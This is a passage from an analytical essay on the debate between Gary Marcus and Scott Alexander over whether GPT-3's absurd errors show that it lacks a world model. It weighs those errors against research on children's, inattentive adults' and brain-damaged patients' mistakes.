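Pinker agrees with Marcus here for his own reasons. Natural selection gave people many goals that trade off against one another, such as comfort, status and the welfare of their relatives, and he thinks this makes human intelligence "a dubious benchmark" for machines. He asks why anyone would want to emulate it, any more than a mechanical engineer would want to duplicate the fragile human body. He would rather have the best possible translator or dishwasher-emptier. But Pinker also considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless, so he would not share Marcus's goal either.

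### Six kinds of failure

For the diagnosis, Marcus relies on a record of failures. He and Davis published the main list in 2020, after a colleague with access to GPT-3, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis sorted the failures into six kinds and gave an example of each:

| Kind | Prompt, in brief | GPT-3's continuation | Their objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological reasoning | A thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it | "You are now dead." | Grape juice is harmless, and shops sell the two juices mixed |
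| Physical reasoning | A dining table is wider than the doorway | The host cuts the door in half with a table saw and removes the top half | People tip the table or take off its legs, and a table saw can't cut a standing door |
| Social reasoning | A lawyer has stained suit trousers and a clean bathing suit | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court | The judge might well hold the lawyer in contempt |
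| Object and individual tracking | The speaker's clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes." | The answer evades the question and loses the location |
| Psychological reasoning | Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to because he has one | Penny adds that he will get a top, and Janet says she will get him one | The reason for Penny's advice has dropped out |
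| Non sequiturs | Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which proves a bad idea | The cigarette keeps falling on the floor, and "he" founds a cremation association | A wrong consequence, then irrelevant nonsense |

Five of the kinds of failure concern particular subjects, and the last can occur in any subject. This range matters to the argument because ignorance of biology might lead a program to treat grape juice as a poison, but it wouldn't lead the program to suggest sawing a door in half. Marcus and Davis attributed all these failures to a single cause, the way GPT-3 learns. On their account, it learns how people use words in relation to other words, but not what the words refer to, so it can find words that go with "grape juice" without knowing that grape juice is a drink.

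The list is also a partial answer to Alexander's complaint that critics keep moving to new examples. Marcus and Davis took the prompt about Jack from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis on how computers might understand children's stories. In his first reply to Alexander, Marcus said that he and Davis had not changed their standards since *Rebooting AI*, which went to press before either of them had heard of GPT-2.

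Marcus stated the diagnosis most strongly in the same reply. He asked whether anyone would seriously claim that GPT-3 or a larger successor had solved any of the six general problems. (He listed them slightly wrongly, with "practical" reasoning in place of "psychological".) He attributed the newer models' gains to more and longer sequences of words, which help a pattern matcher without giving it comprehension. That is what he meant by "zero qualitative change". He expected GPT-4 to make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and thought it might take three paragraphs to make it fail instead of one, but he did not expect it to have a causal model of the world.

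A company can fix examples without fixing the fault by adding the right answers by hand, and there were grounds for suspecting this even before the exchange. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had once invented a different silly explanation each time it was asked. Later it gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. Either patching that question or training the model more generally to admit ignorance would produce this result.

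Marcus remained suspicious of models after GPT-3. In July 2025, after Alexander claimed to have won his bet about AI-generated pictures, Marcus objected that the published prompts might have contaminated the training data. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that ChatGPT 4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. If that is right, the improvement was not limited to the published prompts, though Marcus could still attribute it to a larger number of training pictures.

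Judging a model by kinds of failure sets a standard that is very hard to meet, partly for reasons unrelated to world models. Suppose that a later model answers 95% of everyday questions correctly, and a critic tries 25 questions of each kind. If the errors fall at random, the model gets all 25 of one kind right with probability 0.95^25, or about 28%. The critic therefore finds a failure in any given kind 72% of the time, and on average in about four of the six kinds. By this standard the model has solved only about two of the six, even though it answers far more questions correctly than GPT-3. Marcus could answer that a few failures may be so strange that they cast doubt on the successes. Davis gave a possible example in 2022.

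### The dead cow

In the spring of 2022, researchers had found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved GPT-3's scores on some well-known problem-solving tests. Marcus suspected that the trick depended on the type of problem and asked Davis to look. According to Marcus, Davis found a problem on which it failed within minutes, on his first try. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when the cow would be alive again, and added the phrase. GPT-3 answered that the cow must first be buried, which takes a few hours, and then a new cow must be born, which takes nine months. It concluded that the cow could be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

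This example is better than most because the steps are visible. The model gets the length of a cow's pregnancy about right and sets out its answer like an argument. The mistake is in the last line, where "a new cow" becomes "the cow", a switch that anyone keeping track of the animals would notice. So the phrase meant to elicit reasoning led the model to produce the form of reasoning without keeping track of which cow it was about, as Marcus's diagnosis predicts.

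This is still only one answer. Marcus mentions that he and Davis had used the example somewhere before, so success on a first try is little evidence of how often the trick fails. The question is also loaded because it assumes that the cow will live again. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published that same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) observed that both camps agreed GPT-3 was a text-prediction engine that would go along with any absurd premise.

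Marcus and Davis had printed a version of this explanation in 2020. Their colleague Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and has only read about the world in books. They also quote his sensible remark that nobody would take medical advice from an actor who was only playing a doctor. But an actor who plays along with a resurrected cow may know that dead cows stay dead. GPT-3's error could have come from playing along or from having no model of the world, and the cow prompt can't show which. A plain question about whether dead animals come back to life would have been a better test.

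Playing along with the prompt can explain the answer about the cow, and perhaps the one about the lawyer, because that prompt suggests the bathing suit. It doesn't explain the answer about the dry cleaner's, where the premise is ordinary and the question straightforward. The lack of a world model is still a good explanation of that 2020 answer, although the version Alexander tested in 2022 answered correctly.

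### Evidence that does not come from errors

The diagnosis that a model lacks a world model can fit any result, because failures can be attributed to that lack and successes to having seen more text. It needs independent evidence to do more than describe failures.

Pinker offers some. He treats the Marcus and Davis failures as one form of evidence that the human language capacity doesn't work like GPT-3, and then gives others:

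- GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, but children get pretty good after three years.
- Children need a social setting and things to look at. Hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned from bare text.
- Baby talk is very different from the output of a partly trained GPT.
- People use language to express intentions, while GPT-3 extrapolates text, which people aren't particularly good at.

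None of these depends on the model making blunders, so they would all still apply to a model that made none. Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders. Even if they did, he wrote, this wouldn't show that human language works like a GPT or that such models were approaching AGI.

Pinker's evidence is good on the question he asks, which is whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does. His list weakens Alexander's suggestion that people and GPT-3 are the same sort of "trash heap of patterns", but it doesn't establish Marcus's diagnosis that GPT-3 lacks a world model. A machine might learn in a way no child does and still end up with a serviceable model of the world, and Pinker himself notes that aeroplanes match or exceed natural flyers while working differently.

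Pinker and Aaronson disagreed about what intelligence is. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but argued that anyone would count a simulated Einstein running a thousand times faster as superintelligent. Pinker replied that intelligence is a set of mechanisms that do particular things, and can't be scaled like a quantity. He also said that current AI was not on the road to Einstein, who thought by visualising physical scenarios and manipulating equations. If Pinker is right about mechanisms, Marcus's idea of a missing part makes sense, because adding more of the other parts wouldn't necessarily supply it. But AI may not be missing a part if abilities such as world-modelling can grow out of general learning, as Alexander thinks.

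In June 2025, Marcus argued from the design of language models that they lack world models. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of a set of things. An ant has one, since it tracks its position as it wanders and can walk straight home. A video game has one too, since it stores a map and a list of what each character carries. But nobody can open a language model and point to where it stores facts about a person, or to the procedure that updates them. He cites the comedian Harry Shearer, whom ChatGPT called British although the first page of his Wikipedia entry gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. Marcus says the model reconstructs such facts from scattered bits of text each time, so its answer can change from one day to the next.

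The design argument adds something to a list of errors, but it shows only that language models have no *explicit* world model. Nobody can find an entry for Harry Shearer in a brain either. Marcus knows that neural networks might hold a world model implicitly, and he accepts one study, of the board game Othello, as a solid attempt to show that they do. So the argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the matter.

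The definition is more useful for showing where Marcus disagrees with Alexander. Marcus says that world models must be trustworthy but needn't be complete or perfectly accurate, and that stability is what counts. He can therefore accept that people's models are as messy and full of gaps as Alexander says, but he must deny that they are unstable in the way ChatGPT's view of Shearer was. Alexander's examples of the dreamer and the inattentive adults make this harder to deny, because their grasp of a situation does come and go.

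### "Proves" and "evidence"

Marcus's first complaint in his last post of the exchange was that Alexander had described him as saying GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus said he would never claim to have proved anything, that he weighed evidence and suggested research directions, and that the word made him look like an extremist. In support, he quoted his essay on GPT-2, where he had called the model "an accidental counter-evidence" to the view that minds learn almost everything from experience.

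Alexander answered in an open thread on Astral Codex Ten. He said that proof is hardly worth talking about outside mathematics, and that he had used the word colloquially, to mean evidence so strong that someone asserts the conclusion without caveats or qualifiers. He thought this usage was usually fine but changed the wording because Marcus felt misrepresented. Marcus had also objected to being treated as a lone critic when many others shared his doubts, including Judea Pearl, who works on causality, and Yann LeCun of Meta. Alexander replied that he was focusing on Marcus because Marcus was the person he was arguing with and had tweeted about him 23 times in six days.

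Marcus and Alexander each had a point. In The Gradient, Marcus hedged about the research programme, which he said had failed "so far", but he wrote without hedging that anything in GPT-2 resembling genuine understanding was an illusion. Alexander's colloquial sense of "proves" fits the claim about GPT-2 but misdescribes the one about the programme. Alexander's correction was also incomplete, because his edited post on Astral Codex Ten still describes Marcus as reasoning that GPT's ridiculous mistakes prove that it lacks common sense.

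Marcus's and Alexander's views both predict that GPT-3 will blunder, Alexander's because he roughly estimated that GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain. Since GPT-3's blunders do little to favour either view, Alexander could fairly say that they weren't strong evidence against scaling.

Evidence about how performance changes as models grow would separate the two views better, and Marcus cited some. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests by 442 authors, had just appeared. He reported that many scores improved with size while others did not, and he quoted a conclusion that some progress would require new approaches "rather than scale alone". This evidence supports him more than the bathing suit example does, but it describes the models of 2022, and a score that stays flat over one range of sizes may rise at larger sizes.

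### The later restatements and the promised video

Marcus has kept both claims through several generations of models. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that companies had bet about half a trillion dollars on scaling and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. By December 2025 his tone was a little warmer. He still said that language models lacked world models, but according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he also saw them as useful and as a foundation for what comes next.

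His 2026 version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, answers an essay in *Nature* that claimed AI had already reached human-level intelligence. By then he also had to account for AI's correct solutions to open problems in mathematics. The paper argues that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes. Pigeons trained to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without could then sort pictures they had never seen, but the paper doesn't take this as a sign of flexible reasoning. It also reports a comparison in which language models often reached the same verdicts as people on the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin, however, many people withheld judgement while the models answered confidently.

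This is the best reply to Alexander that Marcus has written or coauthored. If similar successes can come from different processes, so can similar mistakes, and a model that errs like a child needn't be thinking like one. But the same principle counts against the diagnosis, because we can't identify the process behind a failure from the failure alone. Marcus and his coauthors also say current systems are brittle and unreliable outside curated tests. Some of their evidence is old for a claim about 2026, including 2023 studies of workplace tasks.

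In June 2022 Aaronson asked Marcus for tasks that GPT-3 did badly and that he expected GPT-10 to do badly too if nobody added new ideas. Marcus repeated an answer he had given the month before. He said he would post a YouTube video admitting his mistake if a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3, "no extra bells and whistles, just bigger", could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle, open-ended questions about the characters' conflicts and motives, and tell us when to laugh.

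The film test suits Marcus's diagnosis because he holds that people who follow a film build a model of its characters, their motives and what has happened so far, and keep updating it. In the same 2025 essay he cites the computer scientist Vered Shwartz, who showed models short video clips chosen for being unusual. In one, a monkey climbs into a moving bus, snatches a plastic bag and leaves. Viewers saw a theft, but a model described a monkey that explored the dashboard and eventually hopped out. This result supported Marcus's view in 2025, but it doesn't show how current models handle a whole film.

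The harder part of the condition is "just bigger". InstructGPT had already had further training on top of text prediction, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 have had much more. Marcus also said in 2022 that making language models one component of a larger system with a memory for explicit statements would count as a paradigm shift. So he would not have to post the video if a present-day model followed a novel perfectly, because size would not be the only change. The condition is a fair answer to Aaronson, who had asked about scale, but as a test of whether a model understands what it reads, it covers only a kind of machine that the leading companies have stopped building.

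## What the mistakes of children, tired adults and patients show about them

Alexander's argument from human error depends on examples of people who make absurd mistakes but whose understanding nobody doubts. He offered a five-year-old, adults who weren't concentrating, a dreamer and Luria's peasants, and other writers have added patients with brain damage. Psychologists may take such a mistake as a sign that the person lacks an idea or as proof that she has learned one, and quite often they attribute it to the question.

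### The longer row

The five-year-old who answered Marcus's questions scored 73%, and GPT-3 scored 63%. Those percentages fit scores of 11 and 9½ on the fifteen old prompts that Alexander had retested, which would make the gap one and a half questions. Alexander thought she was using the same processes as an adult, only less well. Developmental psychologists have argued for most of a century over whether that is true of young children.

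Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who did most to start the argument over what children's mistakes show, concluded that young children lack a concept of number. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes his best-known evidence. An experimenter lays out ten red checkers and ten blue ones in two matching rows, and the child agrees that the rows have the same number. The experimenter then spreads out the red row. A five-year-old now says that the longer row has more, while an eight-year-old still says the rows are equal. On Piaget's account, summarised in *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, the younger child judges by how the rows look and develops the logic to correct herself at about six or seven.

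Some psychologists still defend a version of this view. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2016) reject the idea that infants start with only sensation and movement, but they agree with Piaget that children sometimes build new means of representing things, which permit "thoughts previously unthinkable". For example, many three-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" perfectly but still hand over a fistful of spoons when asked for three, because they haven't yet worked out what counting tells them.

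A mistake of that sort does mean that the child lacks something, and a psychologist who says so is reasoning much as Marcus does about GPT-3. But the child later acquires the concept without anyone adding a part to her, and Alexander expects the same of larger networks. Piaget held that a child's general mental equipment changes as she grows and limits what she can master at each age, so he would not have attributed her progress to experience alone. Such changes are closer to a change of design than to more training.

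Many failures on Piaget's task have a different cause. In the mid-1970s James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson repeated the task with a teddy bear, and JoVE, which publishes films of laboratory methods, has since demonstrated their procedure. The experimenter tells the child that the bear is naughty and likes to spoil games. With some children she says "Now, watch me" and pushes one row of counters together herself. With others she cries out that the bear has escaped, and uses his paws to push the row together. JoVE tested twenty children aged four to six, who judged the length of strings as well as the number of counters. Of their answers, 12% were right when the adult moved the objects and 62% when the bear did.

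The usual explanation is that the repeated question misleads the child. When an adult deliberately rearranges a row and then asks again which row has more, she seems to be asking about what she has just changed. The bear removes that suggestion without altering the structure of the task, as *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* notes. Even with the bear, nearly four in ten answers were still wrong. A child who is busy watching the bear may also fail to notice that the row has moved, and she would then say "the same" without any grasp of number. Trials in which the bear steals a counter would identify such a child, because she would still say "the same".

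Gelman thought that researchers had been treating a single task as the test of a capacity, concluding that children who passed had it and those who failed lacked it. Her own laboratory used what she called magic, changing a small set of objects while children between two and a half and five weren't looking. If an object was missing, the children said that somebody must have taken one. If the row was longer or an object had changed colour, they noticed but insisted that the number was the same. So they knew which changes affect number, though only for sets of about two to five objects, which they could count.

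Teaching experiments led Gelman to a similar conclusion. Botvin and Murray took first-graders who had failed tests on mass, weight, amount and number, and let them hear classmates disagree about mass and weight. Many then passed, even on number and amount, which the discussion hadn't covered. They also gave different reasons from the classmates who had known the answers all along, so they weren't just repeating what they had heard. Gelman doubted that so short a lesson could teach a child an entirely new concept.

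She also acknowledged that such work can go wrong. An earlier team had reported that two-year-olds pass something close to Piaget's original task. When another researcher checked, the tester who came closest to reproducing the result was the one who expected the two-year-olds to do well. Anyone who tries many prompts on a language model, whether as an admirer or a critic, also risks getting the result they expect.

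Another possibility is that the child understands number but can't resist a competing habit. People learn early that longer rows usually hold more things, and passing Piaget's task may require them to suppress that rule of thumb. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* describes an experiment on whether adults still have to suppress it. If the five-year-old fails because she can't, her mistake is better evidence about her self-control than about her understanding of number.

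This research supports Alexander's modest conclusion well. Anyone who infers from one failed task that a five-year-old has no idea of number will often be wrong. Gelman and the others found a different question that children of the same age got right, and in the case of the bear they could also explain the first failure by something other than what the child knew about number. But Alexander had done only the first of these for GPT-3, with his reworded question about the keys.

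### "Breaked" and the past-tense network

Marcus knew that a mistake can be a sign of knowledge, because he had studied such a mistake with Pinker as a graduate student. Small children say "breaked", "comed" and "eated". They can't have copied these words from adults, who don't say them. A child who says "comed" has evidently worked out that English makes a past tense by adding *-ed*, and has applied the rule to an exception. Often she has already been saying "came" for months, so her speech gets worse as her knowledge grows. Psychologists call this U-shaped development.

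In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker and colleagues measured how often children make errors like "breaked". They collected 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs from the everyday speech of 83 children. The median child made the error in 2.5% of them, and the researchers inferred that children's grammar has no basic fault that they must unlearn. In *Why do children say "breaked"?* (1996), Marcus explained that children store irregular forms in memory and apply the "-ed" rule when memory fails to produce one. Their memory fails more often than adults' because they have heard forms like "broke" fewer times. Adults make the same error with rare verbs, and many would say "strived" because "strove" is hard to recall.

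The error rate mattered because of a rival theory. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network, with no rule written into it, to turn English verbs into their past tenses. They first gave it ten very common verbs, most of them irregular, and then 410 more, most of them regular. The network got the common irregular verbs right at first, began to regularise them when they added the larger set, and then slowly recovered. Since a network with no rule in it had reproduced the child's famous mistake, the mistake no longer proved that children have a rule.

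Pinker and his colleagues replied by examining the errors, including their cause. The network regularised irregular verbs because the share of regular verbs in its training data had suddenly jumped. Marcus and his co-workers found that children make these errors at a steady rate, which doesn't track the proportion of regular verbs in what they or their parents say. According to *Child First Language Acquisition*, a later survey, the burst of new vocabulary that was supposed to set off the errors comes about a year too early to explain them.

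In 1988 Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince also pointed out that the network sometimes produced forms unlike anything a child says, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". It tended to blend a rule with an exception, as in "ated", whereas children usually add *-ed* to the whole verb and say "eated". So even if a machine and a child both got the past tense wrong at the same stage of learning, the details of their mistakes could still suggest that they were forming it in different ways.

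The data on children are less tidy than this account suggests. *More overregularizations after all* (2000) argues that most children would have low overall error rates even if they accepted "eated" as correct for a time. Suppose a child uses 1,000 irregular past tenses, 950 of them from very common verbs on which she errs 1% of the time, and 50 from rarer verbs on which she errs 30% of the time. She makes errors in only about 2.5% of cases overall, yet her grammar for the rarer verbs really is unsettled. The paper also found substantial periods of such errors in three children, Abe, Adam and Sarah, whose speech researchers had followed from the age of two until five. For those children at least, "eated" may have been more than a slip of memory.

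On either reading, the child's error is evidence of learning. It supports Alexander's claim that a creature can make silly mistakes and still have the knowledge they seem to rule out. But the child's mistakes show her knowledge because they follow a regular pattern, and GPT-3's bad answers in 2020 had no comparable pattern. A model that put every lost object back in the last room mentioned would have given Alexander a better parallel, since its errors would at least have suggested a rule. Marcus had much stronger evidence about verbs than he later had about language models. He and Pinker's group counted every irregular past tense in a large body of ordinary speech, including the correct ones. In 2020 he and Davis used only a few prompts, which they had chosen to be hard.

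Marcus didn't conclude from the past-tense debate that neural networks can never learn rules. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he compared 21 networks that researchers had built to form the English past tense, and found that the best ones had a structure close to rule plus memory. He also complained that audiences thought he opposed all networks, when he opposed only one type. The errors of Rumelhart and McClelland's network counted against that network's design, and later designs did much better. Current language models give "ate" as the past tense of "eat".

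### Moses, Linda and the four-horned unicorn

Adults who know that Noah built the ark will often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported that about half of their participants made this mistake. The participants had read the question aloud, so they hadn't misread the name, and they were free to answer that something was wrong with it. The mistake depends on Moses resembling Noah, since both are Old Testament figures with a story about water. People notice the error at once if the question names Nixon instead.

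This is pattern matching in Marcus's sense, by people who have all the knowledge they need. It counts against the rule that nobody who has a model of the situation would ever give such an answer. Everyone accepts that the person had the knowledge because she groans and corrects herself when someone mentions Noah. Closer attention doesn't always prevent the mistake, though, because later experimenters found that many people still miss the false name after a warning that some questions contain one.

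Tiredness produces a similar pattern. Sleep researchers have known since the 1950s that people who have gone without sleep perform fairly normally between lapses of a few seconds, which grow longer and more frequent as the night goes on. Their abilities come back with sleep, so nobody thinks the lapses show what they can or can't understand.

The Linda problem is harder to explain by inattention. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1983 paper, 85% of the students asked to compare the two statements judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Some of them thought it over and kept their answer. Other students were shown two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, the other that Linda sounds more like a feminist. About two in three found the second more convincing. More than half still chose the feminist bank teller when the question took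 the form of a bet.

Other psychologists, among them Gerd Gigerenzer, blamed the wording. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean "plausible", and next to "feminist bank teller", "bank teller" seems to mean one who isn't a feminist. In several studies, people made the error much less often when the experimenter described a hundred women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The two camps ran joint experiments, published by Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman in 2001, but still disagreed about what the results meant.

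The Linda problem has the same structure as a question Gelman reports from work on preschool children. Shown a picture of six roses and two daisies and asked whether there are more flowers or more roses, the children say there are more roses. In both cases people judge a part to be larger than the whole that contains it. The adult version is one of Alexander's better examples, because some people go on making the mistake when they are awake, paying attention and aware of the argument against it. It doesn't resemble GPT-3's mistakes very closely, though. In its answer about the clothes at the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 lost track of the clothes, whereas the students who get Linda wrong keep track of her. They picture her in some detail, perhaps too much, and go wrong when they turn the picture into a probability.

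Alexander's main source on inattention was Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, written just after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Constantin found that the program's sample texts all looked normal when she skimmed them but didn't make sense when she read them carefully. One sample, a press release, named some unicorns after their "distinctive horn" and gave them four horns in the next sentence. In another, a fantasy battle, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Whether she noticed the nonsense depended on her interest in the subject. She saw it in a passage on Spanish history, which she enjoyed, but not in one about video games, which bored her. A few acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. She concluded that OpenAI had a program that could pass for human to "humans on autopilot".

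Constantin's essay mostly describes readers who fail to notice errors, such as GPT-2's four-horned unicorn, rather than people who make such errors themselves. Alexander wrote that most adults make mistakes like GPT's, or gloss over them, unless they concentrate, but Constantin's observations support only the claim about glossing over. Her evidence is also informal, drawn from her own reading and that of some people she knows. She proposed a proper test, which would record brain waves to see whether people detect machine text better when their attention is focused.

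To describe people who produce such text, she borrowed an observation from the economist Robin Hanson. After eighteen years of marking essays as a professor, Hanson thought that the median student learned mainly which words go together. Most students get an exam question wrong if its answer differs from the one those associations suggest. He called talk based on such associations "babbling". But Hanson infers from these errors that the students never learned the subject's deeper structure, not that they understood it and let their attention slip. Marcus draws the same inference about GPT-3, and both men test for understanding with questions where association gives the wrong answer.

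Constantin suggested that machine learning could do what people do effortlessly, by recognising patterns, but that effortful attention and explicit reasoning were generally still beyond it. She wasn't arguing that GPT-2 thinks as people do, and in 2019 her view was nearer to Marcus's than to Alexander's. Inattentive adults give Alexander his counterexample, but they give no reason to believe that GPT-3 was merely inattentive, because the argument that people were inattentive depends on how they answer when they do pay attention.

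### The bears of Novaya Zemlya

Luria's peasants seem at first to be a stronger case, because they were awake and stood by their answers. In the early 1930s he travelled through Uzbekistan, where the Soviet government was collectivising farms and opening schools, and gave logical puzzles to people who mostly couldn't read. He told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. Then he asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. When Luria asked what Luria's own words implied, the man said that someone who hadn't been there could tell nothing from words, but that a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear there could be believed.

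Luria thought such answers showed that the peasants' reasoning was tied to practical experience, and that abstract reasoning develops with schooling and new forms of work. Peasants with even a little schooling solved the puzzles far more readily.

The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found similar refusals in Liberia in the 1960s and 1970s and explained them differently. Scribner sorted people's replies to logic puzzles by the reasons they gave. Villagers without schooling mostly appealed to what they knew rather than to what the puzzle said. When they did accept the puzzle's premises, however, their conclusions nearly always followed from them. On this reading, the villagers could already draw inferences, and schooling teaches the convention of treating a stranger's sentences as true for as long as the puzzle lasts. Luria's peasant was reasonably declining to reason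 from hearsay, and his remark about the old man is itself a sound conditional inference.

If Scribner and Cole are right, a change of framing should reveal people's ability to reason, as the teddy bear did with the children. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) tested something close to this in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*. Adults in Brazil who had never been to school reasoned from strange premises more readily when the experimenter set the story on a distant planet, where they couldn't object that they hadn't seen it.

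The interviews don't help either man much, because most of the answers aren't errors in the relevant sense. They may even count against the comparison between the peasants and GPT-3. Luria told another peasant that there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a certain German city had any. The man said that a large city ought to have camels, setting aside the premise in favour of what he knew about cities. GPT-3 did the opposite in the story about the lawyer, where it followed the hint in the prompt and ignored what any adult knows about courts. Alexander's broader claim, that people owe their skill at abstract logic partly to culture, is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the peasants having been wrong about bears.

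### Patients who have lost a part

Neurologists draw bolder conclusions from mistakes than child psychologists do. If a woman spoke normally last week but can't name a fork after a stroke, they infer that the stroke destroyed something naming requires. They know she had the ability before, and a scan will often show the damage.

A single failure still doesn't show that the brain has a separate part for the lost ability. A patient who can add but can't multiply may have a weakened brain that fails at the harder task first. Neurologists therefore look for a second patient who can multiply but can't add. If they find one, difficulty can't explain both cases, and they conclude that the two abilities depend at least partly on different brain mechanisms. They call such a pair a double dissociation.

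Nineteenth-century studies of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, described two classic types. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with great effort and leave out small grammatical words, but they can follow most everyday conversation. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, with normal rhythm and roughly normal grammar, but they use wrong or invented words and make little sense. They understand little of what others say and often don't notice anything wrong with their own speech. Modern neurologists consider this division too simple, because people with Broca's aphasia also struggle with complicated sentences and strokes rarely damage only one brain region.

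People with Wernicke's aphasia can speak fluently even though their comprehension is badly damaged, so fluency by itself is poor evidence of understanding. Their speech resembles the output of an early language model, smooth but lacking sense. But these patients can often still dress, cook and find their way home. They have kept much of their grasp of the world and lost the connection between it and words. If Marcus is right about GPT-3, it is in the opposite condition, with a great command of words but no grasp of the world.

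Split-brain patients can give explanations that sound good but are false. Surgeons have cut the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. With his left hand, which the right half controls, the patient picked a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

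The patient wasn't lying, and his answer was sensible. The speaking half of his brain knew what shovels and chickens are for but didn't know about the snow, so it filled the gap with the most likely story. This is a good analogy for a model that invents a plausible reference, and it suggests that such inventions don't imply a missing world model. Confabulation therefore gives Alexander a little help with invented facts, but none with absurd scenes like the lawyer in the bathing suit, because the patient's story fitted everything he could see.

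Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2024) made the most careful use of evidence from patients in this debate, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence includes logical reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. They argue that the two competences depend on different machinery in the human brain. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles and play chess. Damage to certain other regions impairs reasoning but leaves language largely intact.

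Mahowald and his colleagues use this evidence to warn against assuming that there is thought behind fluent language, and against concluding that a model knows nothing about language because it reasons badly. They judged that the models of 2023 and early 2024 had largely mastered formal competence, while their functional competence was patchy and often depended on special further training or on connections to other programs. Marcus can claim support from this, because it explains how a system can speak well and think badly, and it suggests that predicting more text may improve a model's language without giving it functional competence. Later models reason far better, but their makers trained them specifically to reason, so the improvement doesn't refute the paper.

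Evidence from brains can't show how a different kind of system must divide its work. The psychologist David Plaut (1995) raised a related difficulty in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. He damaged a neural network that had learned to connect written words with their meanings. Damage in one place made it worse at concrete words, and damage in another made it worse at abstract ones, although he hadn't built in a separate component for either. A double dissociation can therefore appear in a system whose specialised parts grew out of general learning. This fits Alexander's view that much of the brain's division of labour arose in that way.

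Researchers have since tried the neurologists' method on language models. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched 18 models for units that respond more to sentences than to meaningless strings, which is how neuroscientists locate the language areas in a person's brain. Switching those units off made the models much worse at language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did far less harm. The team also found units specialised for reasoning and for social understanding in some models but not in others. Training on text had produced these specialised units without anyone designing them, but a specialised unit may still do its job badly.

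*What does it mean to understand language?*, another 2025 paper, by Colton Casto and colleagues, proposes that the brain's language system reaches only a shallow understanding by itself, and that deep understanding requires it to pass information to regions that build a model of the situation, imagine scenes or recall past events. If so, the part that Marcus says language models lack is real and separate in people. Evidence from patients supports him on that point better than evidence from children or inattentive adults supports Alexander on his. But it can't show that GPT-3, or any later model, lacks such a part. A neurologist who says that a patient has lost an ability knows what the patient could do before the stroke, and a language model has no earlier healthy state to compare it with.

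## Whether people and language models make the same mistakes

A researcher can still give language models and people the same questions and compare their mistakes. Alexander's argument needs this kind of comparison because a humanlike error, strictly speaking, is one that people also make on the same items under the same conditions. Most of his examples don't meet that standard. He compared GPT-3's story about a lawyer with his own dream about a wedding, but no one had tested whether a dreamer would make the same mistake about the lawyer.

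### One child and fifteen prompts

The five-year-old was an exception, because Alexander put Marcus's own questions to her. If, as the scores suggest, she and GPT-3 answered the same fifteen prompts, and if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the gap between her 73% and GPT-3's 63% is

√(0.73 × 0.27/15 + 0.63 × 0.37/15) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 percentage points. The observed gap is only 10 points. The true one could plausibly lie anywhere from 23 points in GPT-3's favour to 43 points in the child's, so the test doesn't show who was better. Alexander would have needed about 170 questions, and a very patient child, to establish that a gap of this size was real.

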